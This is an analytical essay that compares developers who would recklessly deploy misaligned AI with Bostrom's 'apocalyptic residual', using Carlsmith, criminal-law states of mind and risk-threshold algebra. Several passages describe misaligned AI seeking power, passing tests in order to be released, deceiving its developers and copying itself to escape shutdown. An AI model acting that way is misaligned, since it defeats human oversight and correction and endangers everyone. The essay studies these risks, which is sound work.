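# The reckless residual and the apocalyptic residual in catastrophic technology risk

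## Destroying the world on purpose and by carelessness

The apocalyptic residual is the small number of people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to explain why a technology that gave everyone the means of mass destruction would be so dangerous. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, nearly everyone would choose not to, but the few who did could still ruin the world. The bomb would destroy a city only if someone wanted that and acted on it.

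Misaligned artificial intelligence, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could cause a catastrophe without anyone wanting one. It is enough for a developer to be wrong about the system. The reckless residual is the set of developers who could build a dangerously misaligned AI and would use it, though they don't want a catastrophe. They underrate the danger, fail to check for it, or accept it. The name is modeled on Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" and is not an established term.

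The apocalyptic residual and the reckless residual are each a fraction of a larger population. Neither fraction is a useful measure of risk unless we know how many of its members have the means to do the damage. Whether the two groups require different precautions is a separate question.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic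 default condition. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order. It has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
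2. Limited global governance. No dependable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors, states as well as individuals, pursue money, power, status or comfort, and some belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold far short of extinction because he wants to know when carrying on as now would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government. Several hundred people who each destroy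 one city can reach this threshold between them, without knowing of each other and without any of them trying to end civilization.

In the thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have followed if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make.

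Szilard could have said nothing, but others would have discovered the method later. He could have warned his colleagues, but that would have spread the knowledge. If a government had closed its physics departments, many idle physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have had the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

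"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, because devastation would require hundreds of willing users. If the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one such team would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would last a few years at most.

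The danger therefore depends on how many capable actors, those with the means to cause destruction on this scale whatever their motives, also belong to the apocalyptic residual. This residual is wider than its name suggests. Bostrom's list of reasons why a person might set off such a bomb includes hatred, revenge and delusion, but also extortion and curiosity about what would happen. He defines the residual by what people would do and how much they would sacrifice to do it, so it can include people who don't wish for the end of the world.

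### Misaligned AI and its deployment

Developers mostly do not write down the aims of a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well on a measure that only approximates what they want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) gives the example of a boat-racing program that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks. Even a system that scores perfectly may have learned the wrong aim. Carlsmith describes one that learns to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training example. It may have learned to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will find out until it is in a maze where the arrow is not at the exit.

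In a game this is harmless. Carlsmith is concerned about systems that can plan and that understand their own situation. Power and resources are useful for almost any aim, so such a system with the wrong aims has a reason to seek them. It also has a reason to behave well in tests, since passing gets it released.

Deployment means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. Carlsmith treats it as the point where a system moves from the laboratory to a position of real-world influence, but concedes that in practice it can be a long series of small decisions to trust the system with a little more. A system might also break out of its training environment without anyone deciding to deploy it, which he calls unintentional deployment.

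None of this implies that people will deploy dangerous systems. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build a plane that reliably stayed in the air, few people would die in plane crashes, because people would not fly. Similarly, people will not buy a cleaning robot that kills the cat. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A developer whose product might kill everyone also has a strong personal interest in not releasing it.

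This is the best reason to doubt that a reckless residual exists at all, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. He replies, first, that the systems to worry about are the ones that prove useful and seem well behaved in testing, so the usual warning signs are missing. Second, once some actors can build such systems, more will follow unless someone prevents it. Some will be overconfident about their own system or dismissive of the harm it could do, and others will tolerate more risk. This second point concerns the variation among developers more than the typical developer. Bostrom's claim about bomb-makers is similar, but it involves malice instead of error or appetite for risk.

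### Error and terror

Before Bostrom's paper appeared, Émile Torres (2016) complained in *Agential Risks* that scholars of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) studied dangerous tools at length but hardly looked at who might use them. Torres divides these users into agents of terror, who cause a catastrophe on purpose, and agents of error, who cause one by accident. The distinction doesn't affect how bad the result is.

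Torres also claims that far more agents could cause an existential disaster by accident than are likely to cause one on purpose. Torres supports this with a thought experiment in which every person on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who presses it to cause extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else dead, while an accident requires neither. Needing both excludes most states and most political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda, for example, want to change the world and live in it afterwards. Some religious sects have sought mass suicide and others have hoped for the slaughter of unbelievers, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two. Torres worries more about lone individuals with a grudge against everyone.

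The claim is plausible, but it rests on the rarity of one group, not on a count of both. It also concerns how many people could cause a disaster, not how likely a disaster is. A careful person may never make a catastrophic mistake, while someone who wants a catastrophe will keep trying. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), a shorter essay, does turn numbers of agents into a probability of accidental doom, but with invented figures. Torres's most developed example of error is amateur biology, with perhaps hundreds of millions of hobbyists handling microbes. Far fewer organisations could build a dangerous AI, and only they could deploy one by mistake. The claim that there are "far more agents" may therefore be true of biology but not of AI.

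AI complicates the two-way division in another way. Torres lists superintelligence among the agents that might cause a catastrophe on purpose, so a machine could intend a disaster that its developer did not. The reckless residual concerns the developer. Developers who see a real chance of disaster and go ahead anyway fit neither category, because they have neither had an accident nor attacked anyone. The forum post *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World* makes the same point about rival powers, which may be willing to risk destroying each other in self-defence or for gain without being apocalyptic.

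*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broader harms to society from widespread deployment (as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The term "malfunction" describes what the system did but leaves open whether the developer had any idea that it might.

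### Between accident and malice

Bostrom also has a category for accidents, the Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and the default outcome of discovering the technology is unintended devastation. He bases the idea on a real miscalculation from 1954, when American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Years earlier, other scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a similar mistake could have been in that calculation instead.

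In note 26 of the paper, Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. As a technology gets more dangerous, the number of ill-intentioned people needed for devastation falls until it reaches zero. Normally responsible people can then cause devastation by going ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

The reckless residual falls between Type-0 cases and "easy nukes". In a pure Type-0 case, the risk is hidden from everyone, and the key actors would proceed even if they were well coordinated. But the possible danger of misaligned AI is publicly known, and one developer may hold back where another would not. Disaster then depends on a minority, as with "easy nukes", but this minority has ordinary motives. Bostrom comes close to describing this group when he warns that one actor's caution helps little if an "onrush of incautious actors" gets hold of the same technology.

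The reckless may not be a minority, though. In note 29, Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under another heading, Type-2a, which covers powerful actors with incentives to do civilization-devastating harm. The leader in such a race might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Under those incentives, an average developer might launch. "Residual" would then be the wrong word, because the group would include most of the capable actors.

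### The argument

The case for worrying about the reckless residual comes down to four premises:

1. Some AI systems would be catastrophic if deployed.
2. Several actors can build and deploy such a system.
3. Some of those actors will do so, without wanting any harm.
4. Nothing stops them in time.

If all four are true, a catastrophe follows without any action by the apocalyptic residual. The closest published version of this argument is AI Safety Fundamentals' *Global vulnerability*, which describes a period in which many actors have both the capacity and the incentive to deploy catastrophically harmful AI unintentionally. A single well-intentioned organisation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The period begins because people may learn how to build powerful AI well before they learn how to build it safely, and because new capabilities spread quickly. AI Safety Fundamentals say they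 reach this conclusion without assuming that alignment is extraordinarily difficult.

For the sake of the inquiry, we grant the first premise, that someone could build an advanced AI system that would do damage on Bostrom's scale if deployed and left alone. This does not imply that today's systems are catastrophic or that every advanced system would be. Many people reject even this premise. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) says it is a mistake to approach Bostrom's hypothesis mainly through superintelligence. He is more interested in "recipes for ruin", simple and nearly ungovernable procedures for immense destruction that better science might uncover. In a later talk, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers and the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies, rather than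 the possibility that a "rogue" system escapes control. If he is right, which is compatible with premise 1, the chief effect of AI is to give more people access to weapons, and the apocalyptic residual matters more than ever.

Premises 2 and 3 have to be judged together. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual is alarming only if millions of people have the means to cause a catastrophe. With a share that small, a group of twenty capable developers would almost certainly include no such person, and premise 3 requires at least one.

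Premise 4 covers two kinds of failure. Colleagues, regulators or rivals may fail to prevent the deployment, and people may then fail to shut the system down. Carlsmith calls shutting it down "correction" and thinks it might well be enough, though he sees no guarantee. A laboratory that catches its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can switch it off, but an AI is much harder to remove once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Even so, people may have some time to act between deploying a misaligned AI and losing control of it, whereas they have none once a bomb has gone off.

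## What makes a developer reckless

The reckless residual includes developers who underrate the danger, those who fail to check for it, and those who accept it. A warning that stops one of them may not stop another. Criminal law has terms for such differences. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, names four states of mind in which a person can be guilty of causing harm.

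| State of mind | What it means for a harmful result | A developer in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Releases the AI in order to kill people |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants something else, but is sure the AI will kill people |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks the AI may well be dangerous and releases it anyway |
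| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | Never looks for the danger, or misses plain signs of it |

The apocalyptic residual includes both people who would kill billions on purpose and people who would knowingly cause those deaths as a side effect of another aim, such as personal revenge.

The reckless residual includes both recklessness and negligence, so it is wider than a lawyer would expect from the name. Under the Code, if a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough for guilt but negligence is not. That distinction is sensible for deciding whom to punish, but a catastrophe is about as likely whether a developer ignores a warning or fails to notice it.

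Sincere overconfidence is harder to classify. A developer that examined the risk and honestly thought it negligible has not consciously disregarded it, and under the Code an honest mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind the offence requires. The developer may still be negligent, but only if its failure to see the danger was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. If careful developers would have made the same mistake on the same evidence, the error is blameless. We leave blameless error out of the reckless residual because a mistake that everyone would make does not distinguish one group of developers from another.

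Some developers might prefer not to find out whether their system is misaligned. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A developer that thinks its system is probably misaligned, and cancels the test that would settle the question, therefore knows in the legal sense that the system is misaligned. This doesn't mean the developer knows there will be a catastrophe, because the Code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result.

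The most contentious word in the definition of recklessness is "unjustifiable". Hawaii adopted the same wording, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter, its chief drafter, to explain that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the purpose is proper. The reporter's example is a surgeon who attempts an operation that will probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer option. Whether a developer is reckless thus depends partly on what it hopes to achieve and on what would happen if it didn't take the risk.

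### The risk threshold

A little algebra makes this more exact. Suppose a developer gains B if its deployment succeeds, loses L if it ends in catastrophe, and gets nothing by holding back. If the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at p, deploying is worth (1 − p)B − pL to it on average. This is positive when

p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the developer's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead. A company that counts only its own ruin might have B = 1 and L = 9, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. If it also counts everyone else's loss, L might be 999, and the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the ratio of B to L matters more than the units.

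If a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer with L = 999 should refuse to deploy it, but will go ahead if it wrongly estimates the risk at 0.05 per cent. A developer with L = 9 will deploy it even if its estimate is correct. A developer that makes no estimate has nothing to compare with its threshold, and in practice behaves as if the risk were zero.

These three deployments look identical from outside. Under the Code, a developer that relies on a low estimate is negligent or blamelessly mistaken, depending on how it reached the estimate. A developer that counts only its own losses is reckless, and one that makes no estimate is usually negligent. Better tests could correct the low estimate, but they would not correct an L that is small because the developer left out other people's losses.

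### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith asks why anybody would release a system that is in fact misaligned. He divides the decision in a similar way, into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose.

A developer may not know how dangerous its AI is. Its estimate of the risk depends on how hard it looked, how good its tools were, how closely the tests resembled real use, and whether people in the field had met such problems before. The AI itself may also be deceiving the developer. When several developers estimate the same risk separately, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to go first, which causes the "unilateralist's curse".

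The gains include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases, the excitement of discovery and a lead over competitors. Some of these don't depend on alignment. For example, a system that will try to seize power in three years can make a lot of money before then. Decision-makers might also suspect that a system is misaligned but expect to contain it, or expect it to misbehave only rarely and on a small scale.

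Carlsmith compares the losses from AI to those from climate change, which fall mostly on people other than the emitters. But he notes that emitters themselves suffer little, and late, whereas the people who release a deadly AI could be among its first victims. Still, any single deployment may add only a little to the danger, and people have often risked their lives for glory, military victory or science. Carlsmith expects that some developers may knowingly accept a real chance of their own death, though probably not an overwhelming one.

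Competition can make developers more reckless. If one developer cuts back on safety work to move faster, its rivals must do the same or fall behind, which puts more pressure on the first. The developers that spend least on safety may also improve their systems fastest, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith doesn't think this has to happen. Drug companies also compete to be first, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability keep standards up. The more responsible developers may also have more money and talent.

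In his best illustration, scientists engineer a species of chimpanzee that is much cleverer than humans, keep it in a laboratory, and reward it with food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and invent clean energy, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. Then a pandemic breaks out. It would be very hard to leave the chimps in the laboratory, and anyone who did would lose business and elections to people who let them out.

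The people in this story may know perfectly well that the chimps are dangerous, but each of them has an urgent problem that the chimps could solve. If AI is like this, telling developers more about the risk will not stop all of them.

### Risking everyone's lives

The mathematician Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that it is morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without any meaningful guarantee that it won't kill everyone. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

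Häggström compares the taxi driver's gamble with the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to launch when he wrote. GPT-5 would do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, nobody could give a reliable probability, and OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people at risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards without disaster. This is weak evidence against Häggström, since 99 out of 100 taxis would also clear the gap.

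Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström hesitates to rest his case on that calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory. To discuss how much risk is acceptable, he instead uses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept, on humanity's behalf, in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson sets his at 2 per cent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces.

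Häggström doesn't give a figure of his own, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. Others will dispute that judgement, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with developers and that their safety tests can't meet it. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will face, and a clever enough system could deceive the testers.

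He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If each new model carries an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49 per cent (0.98^35). A developer could stay under its threshold with every release and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

Häggström also asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A doctor needs the patient's agreement, but no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto.

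The main objection to this is that people also die while developers wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might cure aging and disease. He thinks developing it is less like playing Russian roulette than having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the average person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk p below 97 per cent. In the threshold formula, B is 1,360 years and L is 40.

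The model compares launching now with never launching, but a developer can usually wait, so its result is not advice to accept a 97 per cent risk. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best choice is usually to launch at once if the risk is low, and to wait months or years, rarely decades, if it is higher. If the risk is extreme and safety work is making no progress, the best choice is never to launch. In many versions of the model, developers do best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

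The daily death toll is also a weaker reason for haste than it seems. About 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of everyone alive. By that measure, a year's delay is worth it if the extra safety work lowers the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point.

Bostrom's calculation deliberately counts only people alive today. Bostrom (2003) also counted future people, and calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

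In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out future people and saying nothing about consent. He also doubts that it captures what people want. He thinks few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges in the paper that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He allows for this by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before, which lengthens the best delays somewhat.

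I think the surgery comparison correctly shows that doing nothing has harmful consequences, but it leaves out the patient's consent, which is what makes surgery acceptable.

 

The choice of B and L can therefore move the threshold from 0.1 to 97 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous a system is can still disagree about whether its developer is reckless.

### Hard cases

Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" is an alternative history in which the first atomic test, in 1945, ignites the atmosphere and ends life on Earth. In the harder version, the scientists know beforehand that there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and would need ten more years of study to settle the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would like to wait, but they may well decide to go ahead because they fear that Hitler will not wait.

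Bostrom does not treat this story as a clear Type-0 accident, even though nobody in it wants a disaster. Type-0 devastation has to be "inadvertent", a word he reserves for bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. Devastation is inadvertent if the key actors would still have gone ahead had they been able to coordinate properly, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. Here they would presumably have waited the ten years, so the story fits Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do devastating harm.

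The project's leaders belong with the reckless because they accept a known risk. It is less clear that they are reckless in the Code's sense, since many people would say that keeping the bomb from Hitler justified a 1 per cent risk. The word "residual" may not fit them either, if most leaders in their position would do the same. But they might have been wrong about their rival. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later suggested that Hitler had heard about the possibility of a runaway chain reaction and that it may have made him less keen on the bomb.

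The real Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, which looks like an honest mistake. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the scientists were shocked. But Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that 15 megatons was not a total surprise. The bomb's designers had calculated that the yield could be that large because the test's scientific staff had asked for a maximum to use in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved lives.

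The fallout did the worst harm, exposing about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even without the unexpected yield, because a 6-megaton explosion would have made a cloud almost as large. The staff knew that a test on a barge in deep water would produce less local fallout, but they put this bomb on a reef because they needed solid ground for their instruments. Kunkle and Ristvet both worked for institutions with a stake in the nuclear program's reputation, but this part of their account does not flatter the program.

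The error about the yield was thus close to blameless, and the staff had allowed for it in planning for their own people's safety. The danger to the islanders is a better example of recklessness or negligence, depending on how much the planners understood.

A developer may also deploy because a worse rival would otherwise do so. Holding back is then no longer free. If the rival's system would have a probability r of causing the catastrophe, holding back costs rL on average, and the threshold rises to

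(B + rL)/(B + L)

With B = 1, L = 999 and r = 20 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to about 20 per cent. Even a developer that counts everyone's losses would then deploy a system with a 15 per cent chance of ending civilization, and would be right to on these assumptions. The developer would not be reckless in the Code's sense, because the risk would be justified. But it would still belong to the reckless residual, which includes anyone who accepts the risk, and a catastrophe would still be a failure of coordination.

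These assumptions are demanding, though. The rival must be certain to deploy if the developer holds back, and must stay out if the developer goes first. Otherwise the developer adds a risk instead of replacing one. Every competitor can also make the same argument, but at most one of them can be the safest. Bostrom responds to the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway by arguing that a developer almost always affects when a technology arrives, since its work would otherwise be a waste of money. Even a month can matter if the world is in danger until it has defences.

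Some developers state the risk openly. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25 per cent. A developer that gives such a figure can't claim to be unaware of the risk. If it would run a 10 per cent risk with its own system, it must think the loss would be at most nine times as large as the gain. At 25 per cent, it must think the loss would be at most three times as large. Running such a risk is reckless unless the developer can justify it. It doesn't amount to knowledge in the Code's sense, which requires practical certainty, because even one chance in four is far from certain.

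However, a figure like this may be about AI as a whole rather than the developer's next system. The developer might also think that its own work reduces the total, which is the argument about rivals again. The figure alone doesn't put a developer in the reckless residual, because that depends on whether the developer would hold back a particular system that was dangerous.

AI successionists are the hardest people to assign to one of the two groups. They believe that AI should succeed humanity, even if humans go extinct, according to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. For a person who sees no loss in human extinction, L is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so no estimate of the risk would deter them. A successionist who deployed an AI expecting it to kill everyone would belong to the apocalyptic residual, even if the motive was high-minded, because Bostrom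 measures devastation in deaths and lost output, and a flourishing machine civilization afterwards would not change the death toll.

But successionists need not welcome every AI. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor", wants an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. An AI that killed everyone to find more green arrows would not qualify. A successionist who released one by mistake would have underrated the risk, like any other reckless developer. The same person can therefore belong to either group, depending on the system.

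Others don't see why it would matter much if machines surpassed or replaced us, though they aren't eager for it to happen. David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes.

It is unclear how common such views are. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls them a niche position with some influential believers, while the Vox article says successionism is not a fringe view. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium that Vox describes, but attending does not imply agreement, and an opinion about the far future is weak evidence of what someone would do with a real system. Still, AI developers are not a random sample of humanity, and this is one apocalyptic motive that may be more common among them than among other people.

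## How many people would destroy the world if they could

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual. The best-known figure comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. He offers no data for this figure. David Althaus, who studies malevolent people and how they gain power, has said he knows of no quantitative estimate of how many people would kill everyone if they could, and no later one seems to exist. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns the few people who have tried to kill everyone.

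### One in a million

Bostrom thinks that if an ordinary adult could easily destroy a city, there is a small but appreciable chance that a randomly chosen person would do it. Among billions of people, some almost certainly would. He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the share of a large population with some trait will be close to each member's chance of having it. He adds that people and their circumstances vary so much that for any action, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people will choose it.

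This is a good argument that the residual is not empty, but it doesn't establish the residual's size. The theorem converts a probability into a number of people, and the probability has to come from elsewhere. At one in a billion, there would be about eight such people on Earth. Civilization would survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that kills billions. In the "easy nukes" case, Bostrom's guess could be 20 times too high and there would still be 400 willing bombers, and he thinks several hundred destroyed cities would amount to devastation. Smaller errors hardly matter, since he thinks even halving the residual would reduce the risk by much less than half.

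The fraction also depends on how long the act takes. Someone who would press a button at the worst moment of their life may feel differently a week later, so more people would use a weapon that takes an afternoon to make than one that takes a year. Publicity would increase the fraction. Bostrom expects that after the first attack the idea would be on everyone's mind, and some people who had never thought of destroying a city would then consider it.

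One in a million is also a guess at the share of people who would destroy a city. A man who would bomb a capital in revenge for a war may not want to hurt anyone elsewhere. The share who would kill everyone, including themselves, must be smaller, possibly far smaller.

### Motives and aims

In *Agential Risks*, Torres sorts the agents who might deliberately cause a catastrophe into superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic" actors with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres adds negative utilitarians, who think the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, because that would end human suffering.

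Torres uses "true omnicide" to mean being willing to die and also wanting everyone else dead. None of the sects in *Agential Risks* met this definition. The Heaven's Gate cult wanted only its own members to die. In 1997, 39 of them killed themselves, expecting to board a spacecraft they believed was following the Hale-Bopp comet. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war but expected its believers to survive.

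Torres thinks the idiosyncratic category probably has the most potential members, and offers as a model the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. They killed 13 people and then themselves, and might have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their main bombs had gone off. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. Torres is a little more cautious in suggesting that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded that people stop having babies, would have pressed a button that sterilised everyone.

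These are guesses about what dead people would have done with a device that didn't exist. Columbine shows that one person can want both to die and to kill indiscriminately, and can prepare for it at length (the pair built 99 improvised explosives), but it doesn't show that hatred of a school extends to everyone on Earth. Another of Torres's cases suggests that a grudge can stay narrow. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had fallen out with his town over zoning, demolished buildings for more than two hours with a bulldozer he had armoured. Sympathetic residents say he took care not to injure anyone, and he was the only person who died.

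Opinions are also weak evidence of how many people would destroy the world. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement believe the planet would be better off without people, but reject violence and coercion.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts dangerous agents by their aims rather than their motives, because the two are largely independent. The table lists the four types of aim Torres identifies, but Torres did not choose the cases.

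| Aim | A case that fits | Did they expect to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a large part of humanity | RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago | Yes, in order to repopulate the Earth |
| Destroying civilization | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | Probably; he wanted people to live without industry |
| Setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | Yes, as a chosen few |
| Causing human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a virus | No |

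Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation. People with any of these aims could cause that, and only the last aim requires them to die themselves. Torres's two conditions are therefore too strict for counting the apocalyptic residual, and describe only its most extreme members.

Being willing to kill millions isn't enough to put someone in the residual. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history, but none of them sought to end all human life, as CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* notes in a summary of the conference where Torres presented the 2023 paper. They wanted a world to rule, and Althaus suspects that people like them are much more common than people who want everyone dead, which is partly why he studies them instead.

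### Plots that failed

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that the chance of terrorists destroying humanity is extremely low in the near to medium term, because the people who want to do it lack the means. Like Bostrom, they think that among eight billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, whether from misanthropy, delusion or a private system of belief.

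Destroying humanity would be much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share the aim. People join violent movements out of love, family duty or a taste for thrills, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that such motives would bring many of them to accept the end of the world. That takes an ideology, and they describe the three they find most plausible:

- **Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Only believers who think they must do the destroying themselves are dangerous. The rest are content to prepare and wait.
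- **Extreme environmentalism** is the belief that humanity, or at least civilization, has to go so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism** could make ending human life look like an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted it.

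When destroying the world would take a team, the need for a shared aim prevents many attempts. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual and teams formed at random, the chance that all five members of a team belonged to it would be one in 10^30. But leaders look for sympathisers, indoctrinate them, and may hide the purpose of the work from others who help. The number of dangerous groups therefore depends less on how many people would press a button to destroy the world than on how many apocalyptic believers are good at recruiting.

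Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, believed that he would emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

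Kallenborn and Ackerman treat Aum as an example of ambition far exceeding capability. Aum and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. The two views are compatible, because Aum was willing to use such weapons but lacked the capability. Its failure is therefore reassuring only as long as such weapons stay hard to make.

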